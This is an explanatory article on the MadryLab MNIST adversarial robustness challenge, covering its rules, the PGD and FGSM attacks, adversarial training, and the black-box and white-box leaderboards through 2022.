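# The MadryLab MNIST challenge: how far stronger PGD attacks lowered a robust model's accuracy

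## The challenge: the model, the rules and the attacks

The MadryLab MNIST challenge was an open contest to fool a single neural network. Aleksander Mądry's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had trained the network to read handwritten digits even in images altered to mislead it, and opened the contest in June 2017. Each entry's score was the network's accuracy on the altered images, so lower was better. The lab's own strongest attack, which used full knowledge of the network, reduced its accuracy to 89.62%. When the lab stopped taking entries in 2022, the record was 88.00%.

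The digits come from MNIST, a widely used set of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, and each of the 784 pixels has a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained the challenge's network design in the ordinary way, and it classified 99.2% of the test images correctly. When they shifted the pixels' brightness in the directions that looked most likely to cause errors, accuracy fell to 6.4%. An input altered within set limits so that a model misclassifies it is called an *adversarial example*.

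### The 0.3 rule

The contest needed a limit on changes to the image, because otherwise an attacker could erase a 3 and draw an 8. The lab's rules let an entrant change every pixel independently by up to 0.3, as long as its value stayed between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A black pixel could rise to at most 0.3, and a gray pixel at 0.5 could end up anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. This kind of limit is called an *l-infinity bound*, and its size is written ε (epsilon).

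There is little room to raise the limit, ε. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker with an ε above 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform gray square, which fools every classifier. Training breaks down at an even lower limit. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) retrained the lab's network at limits from 0.1 to 1.0. At 0.3, it kept 91.14% accuracy under the attack it was trained on. At 0.4, it scored 11.35% on both altered and unaltered images. This is the share of ones in the MNIST test set, so the network was presumably labeling every image a one.

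### What a score under attack measures

The quantity that everyone would like to know is *robust accuracy*: the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under every allowed change. Write f for the network, x for an image, y for its true digit and δ for a change:

robust accuracy = share of images with f(x + δ) = y for every allowed δ

Nobody can compute this number by trying every allowed change, because even if each pixel could only go to the top or bottom of its range, one image would have 2^784 altered versions, or about 10^236. Running an attack instead gives *accuracy under attack*, the share of images that the model still classifies correctly after the one change that the attack produced for each.

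A network's accuracy under any one attack is an upper bound on its robust accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly under every allowed change, because an image that survives that attack may still be misclassified after a different change. Suppose an attack fools the network on 500 of the 10,000 test images. Robust accuracy is then at most 95%. If another attack fools it on 300 further images, robust accuracy is at most 92%, and no later failed attack can raise that bound. Leaving the images unchanged also counts as an attack, though a useless one, so the 98.8% accuracy of the lab's robust network on unchanged images is a valid upper bound too.

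A lower bound on robust accuracy requires proving, for each image separately, that no allowed change alters the model's answer. The share of images with such a proof is the *certified accuracy*.

### How FGSM and PGD search for a bad change

Both of the lab's standard attacks use a loss L(θ, x, y), which grows as the network with weights θ does worse on image x with true digit y. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, shows for each pixel whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss.

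The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014, takes one big step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, not its size. A pixel at 0.5 therefore jumps to 0.8 or 0.2, or stays at 0.5 if its slope is exactly zero. FGSM takes very little compute, but it relies on the slope at the original image holding across the whole jump, and often it doesn't.

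*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many small steps and works out the gradient afresh before each one:

x(t+1) = Proj[ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x(t), y)) ]

Here α is the step size, and Proj moves any pixel outside its allowed range to the nearest allowed value. The attack script, *pgd_attack.py*, does this by clipping each pixel first to within ε of its original value and then to between 0 and 1. The script can start from the original image or from a random point nearby, which it generates by adding a random amount between −0.3 and 0.3 to each pixel.

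The number of steps can determine whether the attack finds an adversarial example. Suppose a pixel has an original value of 0.5, so it can range from 0.2 to 0.8. The random start puts it at 0.25, the step size is 0.01, and the gradient points towards brighter at every step. After forty steps the pixel has reached 0.25 + 40 × 0.01 = 0.65. If the image fools the network only when this pixel is at 0.8, forty steps are too few to find the adversarial example. A hundred steps are enough, because the pixel reaches 0.8 on step 55 and the projection holds it there for the other 45.

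A third of the random starts for this pixel are, like 0.25, below 0.4 and therefore too low to reach 0.8 in forty steps. Pure black and pure white pixels don't have this problem, because their allowed range is only 0.3 wide. Sharma and Chen avoided the problem by using a step size of 2ε/40, or 0.015 at the challenge's limit, which lets every pixel cross its full range in forty steps.

An attacker also has to choose the loss. *Cross-entropy loss* is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the true digit, and it is the usual loss for training a classifier. The *CW loss* works on the raw scores that the network computes before it turns them into probabilities:

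CW loss = (highest score of any wrong digit) − (score of the true digit)

Once this gap is above zero, the network has misread the image. CW stands for Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who listed seven candidate formulas for an attacker's objective in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). One of them compares raw scores in this way for an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer. The challenge's script adapts it for an attacker who will accept any wrong digit, and stops rewarding the attack once the wrong digit leads by 50. Cross-entropy depends on all ten scores and the CW loss on only two, so they can push an image in different directions, and the network will misread some images under one attack but not the other.

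PGD can also get stuck at a nearby peak of the loss, and which peak it reaches depends on where it starts. *Random restarts* address this by running the attack again from other random starting points, and an image counts as broken if any run succeeds. Restarts take a lot of computing. Fifty runs of a hundred steps need 5,000 gradients for each image, or fifty million for the test set.

### The network and its training

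The lab built its defense from the same ingredients. Mądry and colleagues set out to find weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where S is the set of allowed changes and E is the average over images and their labels. It is easiest to read this from the inside. The inner half, the max, is the attacker's problem: with the weights fixed, find the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer half, the min, is the trainer's problem: choose weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. If the trainer could push the worst-case loss to nearly zero, then no allowed change would fool the network.

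Nobody can solve the inner half exactly for a network like this, so the lab approximated it with PGD. In this method, called *PGD adversarial training*, the lab ran PGD against the current weights for each batch of training images, then adjusted the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the justification. Danskin's theorem allows the trainer to compute the weight update at the worst-case image and ignore the fact that the worst case moves when the weights do. But the theorem requires a smooth loss and an exact maximum. The lab had neither, and relied instead on the observation that the loss on altered images kept falling during training.

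FGSM would have approximated the inner half with much less computation. But *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that the trainer's problem then has two solutions. In the good one, the network becomes hard to fool. In the bad one, its loss curves so sharply around each training image that a single gradient step points the wrong way. This is called *gradient masking*: a model's gradients mislead attacks, so it looks more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues found an extreme case on CIFAR10, a set of small color photographs. A network that they had trained on FGSM examples was 95.1% accurate under FGSM and 0.0% accurate under seven steps of PGD.

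The challenge network is small, with two convolutional layers that slide filters across the image, 32 in the first and 64 in the second. A pooling step after each layer keeps the largest value in every 2 by 2 block, and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units then leads to the ten digit scores. During training, the lab ran forty PGD steps of size 0.01 at ε = 0.3 from a random start. These are the settings from the pixel example, so some gray pixels could not reach the far end of their range in one run. The lab used no restarts in training because each image got a new random start every time it was reused.

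The conference version of the lab's paper, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2018), says adversarial training with k attack steps is slower than standard training by a factor of k + 1, which is 41 here. By the end of training, the network classified every training image correctly even under PGD. The contest used the test images, which were not used in training.

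### Secret weights and black-box entries

The lab trained the robust network twice, from different random starting weights. It published one copy, the public model, and withheld the weights of the other, the secret model that entrants had to fool. It also released the training code and the network's design. This setup is usually called a *black-box attack*, in which the attacker has no access to the model's weights, while a *white-box attack* uses them. Tramèr and colleagues divide black-box attackers into two kinds. A non-interactive attacker knows the training procedure and the design, and builds adversarial examples on a substitute model in the hope that they will transfer to the target. An interactive attacker can also query the target.

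Entrants had almost no interaction with the secret model. An entrant emailed the lab one file containing an altered copy of all 10,000 test images. The lab checked that every pixel was within the allowed limits, ran the model, and sent back its prediction for each image and the overall accuracy. At the outset, the lab had published a cryptographic fingerprint of the secret model's file so that anyone could later check that it hadn't swapped in a different network.

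Mądry and colleagues invited outside attacks because other researchers had broken most earlier defenses with attacks that the defenders hadn't tried. They admit that one can never be certain a given attack has found the "most adversarial" example. They expected outsiders to help them measure the network's robustness more accurately, and perhaps to find new methods of attack. They also hoped that later work on defenses would copy the format, making results easier to reproduce and compare. The challenge also tested their conjecture that no attack working only from gradients would find much worse changes to an image than PGD does. They had run PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images, and the final losses had clustered tightly, which supported the conjecture.

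The lab seeded the leaderboard with its own transfer attacks on 28 June 2017. It planned to run the contest for about two months, then extended it to 15 October after a rise in interest. These are the entries on the black-box board:

| Attack | Entrant | Date in 2017 | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGAN | AdvGAN team | 25 September | 92.76% |
| PGD against three separately trained robust copies | Florian Tramèr | 5 July | 93.54% |
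| FGSM, CW loss, on "model B" | Florian Tramèr | 29 June | 94.36% |
| FGSM, CW loss, on the ordinary public network | the lab | 28 June | 96.08% |
| PGD, cross-entropy, on the ordinary public network | the lab | 28 June | 96.81% |
| Gaussian filter on selected pixels, on the robust public network | anonymous | 27 August | 97.33% |
| FGSM, cross-entropy, on the robust public network | the lab | 28 June | 97.66% |
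| PGD, cross-entropy, on the robust public network | the lab | 28 June | 97.79% |

The choice of substitute mattered. Tramèr's first entry and the lab's best one used the same attack and the same loss, but Tramèr's lowered accuracy by 1.72 points more because it started from model B, a network of a different design. This fits a finding by Tramèr and colleagues that attacks on adversarially trained models transfer better from a different design than from the same one. Tramèr's 93.54% entry relied on the idea that an image that fools three independently trained copies of the robust network at once is more likely to fool a fourth. PGD on a single robust copy came last on the board, slightly behind FGSM on that copy, which shows that a stronger attack on the substitute isn't always a stronger attack on the target.

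AdvGAN, the winner, uses a trained neural network to alter images instead of following the gradient separately for each one. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) described the method in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*. The network, called the generator, takes an image and outputs a change to it. Its training loss rewards changes that fool the target, rewards altered images that another network can't distinguish from real ones, and penalizes changes that are too large. Once trained, the generator takes under a hundredth of a second to process 1,000 images. To attack a black box, the team first trains an imitation of the target on the target's outputs, then keeps updating the imitation on the generator's newest images. On an undefended MNIST network, this updating raised the success rate from 30.7% to 93.4%.

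AdvGAN reduced the secret model's accuracy to 92.76%, or 724 misread images out of 10,000, including the hundred or so that such a network misreads without any attack. When Xiao and colleagues trained the generator directly on the robust public model's weights, accuracy on that model fell to 88.93%. The public model is a separate network, a twin of the secret one, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable, but the gap suggests that much of the resistance on the black-box leaderboard came from the secrecy of the weights. The challenge also drew few entries, about fifteen by Mądry and colleagues' count at the time of their conference paper.

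A later attack lowered accuracy further without using the weights, but it needed more access than the contest had offered. SignHunter, described in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019), queried the secret model as a black box, although the model was public by then. It reduced accuracy to 91.47%, with an average of 233 queries for each successful attack.

The lab released the secret weights on 19 October 2017, four days after the black-box contest closed. On 6 November it opened a leaderboard for white-box attacks on the same network, with its own FGSM and PGD runs as the first entries. It accepted submissions until 3 May 2022.

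## What the lab's own attacks found

The six attacks with which Mądry and colleagues opened the white-box leaderboard were FGSM, a single run of PGD, and PGD with restarts, each with both losses. This is the accuracy that each attack left:

| Attack | Cross-entropy loss | CW loss |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 96.36% | 96.40% |
| PGD, 100 steps, one run | 92.52% | 93.04% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 random restarts | 89.62% | 89.71% |

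Replacing FGSM with one run of PGD lowered the network's accuracy by a further 3.84 percentage points with the cross-entropy loss and 3.36 with the CW loss. Adding restarts lowered it by another 2.90 points with cross-entropy and 3.33 with CW.

The two lowest scores, 89.71% with the CW loss and 89.62% with cross-entropy, both came from attacks with 100 steps and 50 restarts. Only the loss differed, so the 0.09 points between them don't measure how much a stronger attack lowers the network's accuracy. The gap is a net difference of nine images out of 10,000. For example, cross-entropy might have fooled the network on 30 images where CW failed, while CW fooled it on 21 where cross-entropy failed. The drop from single runs to 50 restarts is more than thirty times as large as this gap.

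The nine-image gap between the losses is probably real, though tiny. Every run starts from random points, but results vary little when each attack uses many restarts. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, repeated a 40-step attack with 20 restarts three times on the same network and found an average accuracy of 90.31%, with a spread of only 0.02 points. Single runs vary more. Liu and Tsang (2020), in *Towards Sharper First-Order Adversary with Quantized Gradients*, ran 200-step PGD five times and got an average of 92.79% and a low of 92.56%. With 50 restarts they got 89.49%, close to the lab's figure.

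Attacks using the cross-entropy loss lowered accuracy slightly more than those using the CW loss in all three rows, but the gap shrank from 0.52 percentage points in single runs to 0.09 with restarts. Presumably many images that the model classifies correctly after an attack from one starting point are misclassified when the same attack starts from another.

### Why restarts help

Since one successful run is enough, even a small chance of success per run adds up. If a single run breaks an image with probability p, and the runs are independent, then

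chance that N runs break the image = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If one run has a probability p = 2% of breaking an image, the chance that at least one of fifty runs breaks it is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. At p = 10% the chance rises to 99.5%, and at p = 0.1% it is only about 5%.

The baselines also show that p varies greatly between images. The network misread 748 images (7.48%) under a single cross-entropy run and 1,038 under fifty runs, which left it 89.62% accurate. Both counts include the images it misreads without any attack. If every image had the same 7.48% chance of breaking, fifty runs would have left the network about 2% accurate. So most images almost never break under this attack, some break nearly every time, and restarts make a difference on the images in between.

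*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) shows why the starting point matters so much, using a toy example with one pixel and three classes. Brightening the pixel raises the score of one wrong class, but never enough to overtake the true class. Darkening it raises the score of the other wrong class enough to overtake the true class. The CW loss therefore rises in both directions, and PGD climbs whichever slope it starts on. Half of the starting points lead to the bright end, where the attack fails. With two random starts, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5², or 75%.

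Gowal and colleagues found signs that the lab's MNIST network has many such slopes. They compared the gradients of its scores at random points within the allowed range around test images. A linear function would have the same gradient at every point, but the network's gradients varied a lot, much more than those of a smaller MNIST network the team had trained. The team concluded that on the lab's network the number of restarts matters much more than the choice of loss, as the six baselines also suggest.

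### Steps and restarts in the lab's paper

The lab's paper has its own white-box results, which separate the effect of restarts from the effect of steps. Mądry and colleagues used the cross-entropy loss for these four attacks:

| PGD attack | One run | 20 restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 steps | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Increasing the attack from 40 steps to 100 lowered the network's accuracy by 1.4 percentage points with a single run and 1.1 points with twenty. Restarting the attack to make twenty runs instead of one lowered accuracy by 2.8 points at 40 steps and 2.5 points at 100. These effects aren't directly comparable, because twenty runs need twenty times as much computation as one, while 100 steps need only two and a half times as much as 40.

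*WITCHcraft* (2019) lists the accuracy of the lab's released MNIST network as 92.52% under 100-step PGD, the same figure as on the leaderboard, and 91.91% under 500-step PGD. Using five times as many steps therefore lowered accuracy by 0.61 points. The attack that Tashiro and colleagues repeated used 800 steps across twenty short runs and lowered accuracy to 90.31%. The comparison is rough because they used a larger step size and a CW-type loss, but many short runs seem to be a better use of computing here than one long run.

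The paper also reports results for the same attack with and without access to the network's weights. PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts reduced accuracy to 89.3% when it used the network's own gradients, but only to 95.7% when it used gradients from an independently trained copy. That 6.4-point difference is larger than any reduction the lab achieved by adding restarts.

The paper's figures and the leaderboard's probably describe different networks, so comparing them would be a mistake. The lab had trained two copies, one public and one secret. FGSM involves no random choices, so it should give the same score every time on the same network, yet it left 95.6% accuracy in the paper and 96.36% on the leaderboard. PGD left 89.3% with twenty restarts in the paper and 89.62% with fifty on the leaderboard, though adding restarts shouldn't make the attack weaker. Accuracy on unaltered images also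 differs between sources. The paper reports 98.8%, and *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) reports 98.53% for the lab's MNIST model.

### PGD as a "universal" first-order adversary

The challenge was based on a conjecture that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. This conjecture was about more than one network's score. Mądry and colleagues called such attacks "first-order" and PGD a "universal" adversary among them. If they were right, a network that withstands PGD should withstand all other first-order attacks, including ones not yet invented. This is a big part of the case for training on PGD examples alone.

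The lab's main evidence, the tight clustering of final losses across 100,000 random starts, came from five MNIST images and five CIFAR10 images. The losses clustered on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, with no outliers. The runs ended at different peaks, since the end points were about as far apart as random points in the allowed range, and the loss dipped along the straight line between any two of them. This suggests that the loss has many separate peaks of nearly the same height, so it hardly matters which one an attacker reaches.

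*Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) gives this picture some theoretical support by showing that the peaks become more similar in height when the inputs have a smaller scale. But the analysis covers a network with random weights, at the start of training, and the conjecture is about trained networks.

Although the peaks are so alike, restarts lowered the network's accuracy by three points because accuracy depends on a threshold. With ten digits to choose from, the network must misclassify an image if it gives the true digit a probability below 0.1 (a cross-entropy loss above 2.3), and must classify it correctly if that probability is above 0.5 (a loss below 0.69). An image whose peaks lie between these two losses can be classified correctly after one run and misclassified after the next, even when the two runs reach nearly equal losses.

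Five images per dataset is also a small sample for finding rare cases. Restarts broke 290 more images in the cross-entropy baseline. If only those 290 out of 10,000 were sensitive to the starting point, a random sample of five would include at least one of them about 14% of the time. The 100,000 restarts therefore provide strong evidence about the chosen images but little about unusual ones.

Mądry and colleagues' experiments could not rule out isolated peaks with a much higher loss, but they thought gradient methods would have trouble finding them. They compared this to modern cryptography, which considers only attackers with limited computing power. On this view, a network can be secure in practice even if some change to an input would fool it, as long as nobody can find that change in a reasonable time.

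*Distributionally Adversarial Attack* (Zheng, Chen and Ren, 2018) was an early test of the conjecture. Its attack used only gradients but moved a whole batch of images together, so each image's step also depended on the gradients of the others. One run lowered the accuracy of the lab's MNIST network to about 90.5%, compared with about 92.5% for one run of PGD, so a single run of PGD is not the strongest first-order attack. But PGD with fifty restarts had already lowered accuracy below 90.5%, so the result does not refute the conjecture for PGD with restarts.

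Mądry took a more cautious position in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defenses that he co-wrote. It warns that "there is no universally strongest attack" and that the best attack on one model may do much worse on another. The warning covers attacks of every kind, so it doesn't strictly contradict a conjecture about first-order attacks, but the guide does advise against relying on PGD alone.

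### Two networks that did much worse

Restarts lowered the robust network's accuracy by three points. By comparison, FGSM had reduced the lab's ordinarily trained network to 6.4% accuracy without any restarts.

A defense called *logit pairing* is more instructive because it looked good at first. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained networks to give similar logits, the raw scores that the CW loss compares, to pairs of images. One version, *clean logit pairing*, takes less compute because both images are unaltered and training doesn't require running an attack. They reported that this version was competitive with adversarial training on two datasets.

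Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained their own MNIST networks with both methods and attacked them on 1,000 test images, with the same limit of 0.3:

| PGD attack | Clean logit pairing | PGD adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps of 0.01, one run | 62.4% | 95.2% |
| 200 steps of about 0.2, one run | 29.1% | 92.7% |
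| 200 steps of about 0.2, up to 10,000 restarts | 4.1% | 88.0% |

Taking more and larger steps accounts for 33.3 points of the fall in accuracy from 62.4% to 4.1%, and restarts account for the other 25. The adversarially trained network lost 2.5 points to the change in steps and 4.7 to restarts.

Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the final losses of 10,000 PGD runs on single images. On some images, PGD fooled the logit-pairing network only when it happened to start at a good point. Those runs seem to have found the isolated loss peaks that Mądry and colleagues had said might exist. The defense had made adversarial examples hard to find by following gradients, but it hadn't removed them.

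An attack that uses no gradients, introduced in *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), confirmed this. It changes randomly placed square patches of the image and keeps a change only if it brings the network closer to a mistake. One run lowered the logit-pairing network's accuracy to 6.1%, almost as low as PGD got it with 10,000 restarts. The network had always had this weakness, but its gradients made it hard for PGD to find.

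### How much a small drop can show

Restarts give fairly good evidence about images that PGD breaks easily. An image with a 6% chance of breaking in each run would survive fifty runs less than 5% of the time, so few such images can remain unbroken. But an image with a 0.1% chance would survive fifty runs about 95% of the time, and would almost certainly break within 10,000. The 88.0% accuracy that Mosbach and colleagues measured on their adversarially trained network with 10,000 runs is therefore stronger evidence than any result with fifty restarts, although they used only 1,000 images.

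More restarts won't help if PGD can't reach a misclassified version of an image from any starting point. Every run uses the same loss, step size and update rule, so all the runs are prone to miss the same adversarial examples. The lab had also trained this network on PGD with cross-entropy, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns that testing a network with the attack it was trained on is likely to overestimate its robustness.

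The guide also recommends doubling the number of steps to check that the attack doesn't get stronger. In the lab's single runs, more steps still helped: 500 steps fooled the network on more images than 100 did. The lab's other settings could also be improved. Gowal and colleagues kept to 100 steps and 50 restarts but tuned the rest of the attack, which lowered the network's accuracy from 89.62% to 89.03%.

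## Later attacks on the white-box leaderboard, 2018 to 2022

From May 2018 to August 2021, researchers outside the lab added twelve attacks to the white-box leaderboard. The last one left the network 88.00% accurate, 1.62 percentage points (a net 162 images) below the lab's best result of 89.62%.

| Attack | Entrant | Listed date | Accuracy left | Net images gained on the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
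| First-order attack on logit difference for optimally chosen target label | Samarth Gupta | 23 May 2018 | 88.85% | 77 |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack | Tianhang Zheng | 13 August 2018 | 88.79% | 6 |
| Interval Attacks | Shiqi Wang | 6 January 2019 | 88.59% | 20 |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack merging multiple hyperparameters | Tianhang Zheng | 13 January 2019 | 88.56% | 3 |
| Interval Attacks | Shiqi Wang | 28 February 2019 | 88.42% | 14 |
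| MultiTargeted | Sven Gowal | 28 August 2019 | 88.36% | 6 |
| First-Order Adversary with Quantized Gradients | Zhuanghua Liu | 16 October 2019 | 88.32% | 4 |
| Square Attack | Francesco Croce | 14 January 2020 | 88.25% | 7 |
| PGD with Output Diversified Initialization | Yusuke Tashiro | 15 February 2020 | 88.13% | 12 |
| Adaptive Distributionally Adversarial Attack | Tianhang Zheng | 29 February 2019 | 88.06% | 7 |
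| PCROS Attack | Chen Wan | 28 October 2020 | 88.04% | 2 |
| Guided Local Attack | Siyuan Yi | 30 August 2021 | 88.00% | 4 |

The 88.06% entry is dated 29 February 2019, but 2019 was not a leap year. The right year is probably 2020, because Gowal and colleagues reported that their 88.36% from August 2019 ranked first, which it could not have done if the lower 88.06% had already been listed. If the year is 2020, each of the twelve entries set a new record when it was added.

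Gupta's attack accounts for 77 of the 162 images. Its title suggests that it picks one wrong digit for each image and raises that digit's raw score relative to the true digit's. The other eleven entries together gained only 85 images over more than three years.

### How the attacks differ from plain PGD

The Distributionally Adversarial Attack moves images jointly, in batches of 100 to 200. In the version that did best, Zheng and colleagues replaced the gradient in each PGD step for image i with

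∇L(xᵢ) + (c/M) · Σⱼ [ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) · ∇L(xⱼ) + ∇ⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) ]

Here M is the number of images in the batch, c sets how much weight the other images get, and ∇ⱼ is the gradient with respect to xⱼ. K is close to 1 for nearly identical images and close to 0 for very different ones. The first term in the brackets moves an image in directions that raise the loss on similar images. The second moves it away from similar images, which spreads out the altered batch. With c = 0 or a batch of one image, the attack is ordinary PGD.

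Zheng and colleagues ran each attack with 200 steps and 50 random starts. PGD left the network 89.49% accurate, and PGD with momentum, which carries over part of the direction from earlier steps, left it 89.29% accurate. Moving the images jointly left it 88.79% accurate, 0.70 points lower than PGD. In ten images that only the joint attack had made the network misclassify, PGD had scattered its changes across the whole image, while the joint attack had concentrated them around the digit.

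The Interval Attack addresses PGD's tendency to get stuck at a nearby peak. In *MixTrain*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018) proposed taking each step's direction from a whole region instead of a single point. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019) developed the idea into the leaderboard attack in *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals*. The attack computes two parallel linear bounds guaranteed to enclose the network's output for every input in the region, and moves along their shared slope. For example, if the input x lies between 0 and 1 and the output must lie between 2x and 2x + 3, the slope is 2.

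The bounds are too loose to be useful over a wide region and add little to the ordinary gradient over a tiny one. The attack therefore starts with a small region and widens it until the bounds no longer rule out a misclassification, or until the region reaches half of the allowed limit. After a set number of these steps, it switches to ordinary PGD to search for an adversarial example.

Output Diversified Initialization changes only where PGD starts. Random changes to the pixels often leave the network's ten scores almost the same, so many restarts may effectively begin at the same point. For each restart, Tashiro and colleagues instead give every score a new random weight between −1 and 1, then take two gradient steps that raise the weighted sum of the scores. On the lab's CIFAR10 network, the scores at these starting points differed about 15 times as much as those at random ones.

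On the MNIST network, the method at first lowered accuracy only from 90.31% to 90.21%, a difference of ten images, with 20 restarts and an equal compute budget. The 88.13% on the leaderboard came from a tuned version with 1,000 steps and 1,000 restarts.

Square Attack, the gradient-free search with random square patches, needs only the network's scores. It starts by shifting each column of pixels up or down by the full 0.3. Each later change moves every pixel in one square to the top or bottom of its allowed range. Andriushchenko and colleagues began with squares that covered 80% of the image, about 25 by 25 pixels, and made them smaller as the search went on. They chose squares because a convolutional filter processes a small square patch of the image. Among shapes with the same number of pixels, a square contains the largest number of complete patches, so changing it can affect the filters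 most. With 50 restarts of up to 20,000 queries each, the attack lowered the model's accuracy to 88.25%. This was the record on the white-box leaderboard for a month in early 2020, even though the attack did not use the network's weights.

Zheng's second entry merged results from several settings of the joint attack, and the third was an adaptive version of that attack. Liu's entry used quantized gradients, which are rounded to a few levels, whereas PGD keeps only the sign. The leaderboard lists the last two attacks, Wan's PCROS and Yi's Guided Local Attack, without a description of how they work. They fooled two and four more images, respectively.

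### How far tuning and restarts go

MultiTargeted came out of a study of plain PGD. Gowal and colleagues thought that attacks were becoming too complicated to adapt to new networks, so they went back to PGD and tuned its loss, step size and optimizer, which is the rule that turns a gradient into a step. They usually started with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts each pixel's step using its recent gradients, together with the CW loss and a step size that began at 0.1 and fell tenfold twice during the run. The common combination of sign steps, a fixed step size and cross-entropy loss did worse than a tuned attack on every dataset and network they had tested over the previous year.

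With the 100 steps and 50 restarts that MadryLab used, tuning PGD made the MNIST network misclassify 59 more images, a larger gain than any leaderboard entry after Gupta's made.

MultiTargeted changes the loss so that each run raises only one assigned wrong digit's score relative to the true digit's. Nine runs cover every wrong digit. With the CW loss, a run can move towards a wrong digit whose score never overtakes the true digit's. In the one-pixel example, PGD with the CW loss and two starts succeeds 75% of the time, while MultiTargeted always succeeds because one of its two runs targets the class whose score can overtake the true class's.

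Gowal and colleagues proved more generally that nine runs are certain to find the worst possible change if the network's scores are linear functions of the pixels throughout the allowed range. The difference between each wrong digit's score and the correct digit's score is then also linear, so it has no false peaks, and each run maximizes one of the nine differences.

The lab's MNIST network is far from linear, and on it MultiTargeted did worse than plain PGD:

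| Attack | Runs per image | Gradient steps per image | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps | 50 | 5,000 | 89.03% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 180 | 180,000 | 88.49% |
| MultiTargeted, 1,000 steps | 20 for each wrong digit | 180,000 | 88.89% |
| MultiTargeted, 1,000 steps | 180 for each wrong digit | 1,620,000 | 88.45% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 1,800 | 1,800,000 | 88.21% |
| MultiTargeted, 1,000 steps | 200 for each wrong digit | 1,800,000 | 88.43% |

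The best evidence that restarts matter more than the loss on this network comes from comparing MultiTargeted with PGD. MultiTargeted with 180 runs for each wrong digit left the network 88.45% accurate, and PGD with 180 runs in total left it 88.49% accurate. MultiTargeted took nine times as many gradient steps to fool the network on four more images. On most images, its runs at eight of the nine wrong digits were presumably wasted, and the remaining digit got 180 runs, the same number as in PGD.

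Because the network's gradients vary so much within the allowed range, even the score of a single wrong digit has many separate peaks. A run aimed at the best digit to target can therefore still climb the wrong peak, and only more starting points help. On the team's smaller MNIST network, whose gradients vary less, MultiTargeted lowered accuracy to 73.56%, compared with 74.13% for PGD with the same amount of compute.

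Each additional misclassified image takes more and more restarts to find, though. Raising the number of gradient steps from 5,000 to 180,000 made the model misclassify 54 more images, and a further tenfold increase to 1.8 million added 28.

The leaderboard never showed Gowal and colleagues' best result. They entered a mixture of MultiTargeted and PGD that lowered accuracy to 88.36%, although their plain PGD had lowered it to 88.21%. If they had entered plain PGD instead, neither the quantized-gradient attack nor Square Attack would have set a record. When an image counted as broken if any of the team's three attacks broke it, accuracy fell to 88.18%, only three fewer correctly classified images than with PGD alone.

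### The dispute over PGD as a universal adversary

Wang and colleagues say that the Interval Attack refutes the lab's conjecture that PGD is a universal first-order adversary. They repeated the lab's test with 100,000 random starts on two images. PGD failed from every start, and its losses clustered tightly, as the lab had reported. The Interval Attack succeeded from more than 50,000 of the same starts. So a tight cluster of losses doesn't mean that PGD has found the highest loss, or even that higher losses are hard to reach.

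However, Wang and colleagues had picked the two images from those that the Interval Attack could break and PGD could not, so the examples prove that such images exist but not that they are common. They seem to be rare on the lab's network. The Interval Attack lowered the network's accuracy to 88.42% at best, and PGD with 1,800 restarts later lowered it to 88.21% without computing any bounds.

Wang and colleagues also report that their attack fooled the lab's network on 61% more images than PGD did, 11.6% against 7.2%. But 7.2% is about what a single run of PGD achieves. The lab's own attack with 50 restarts had already fooled the network on 10.38% of the images, and the gain over that attack is about 12%.

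Wang and colleagues had stronger evidence for the Interval Attack from two other MNIST networks, both fully connected and trained with PGD adversarial training. They gave the attacks equal running time, enough for about 7,200 PGD steps on the smaller network and 42,000 on the larger. On the smaller network, the Interval Attack succeeded on 56.2% of images, compared with 39.2% for PGD. On the larger, the rates were 44.4% and 34.4%. PGD might have caught up with more time, as it did on the lab's network, but nobody tested this.

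Wang and colleagues count their attack as first-order because it moves along a slope and uses no second derivatives. But the slope comes from a bound over a region, which contains information that the gradient at a single point does not, so a defender of the conjecture could say that the attack is not first-order. The joint attack of Zheng and colleagues is a cleaner test of the conjecture because it uses only ordinary gradients. It beat PGD by 0.70 points at equal steps and restarts.

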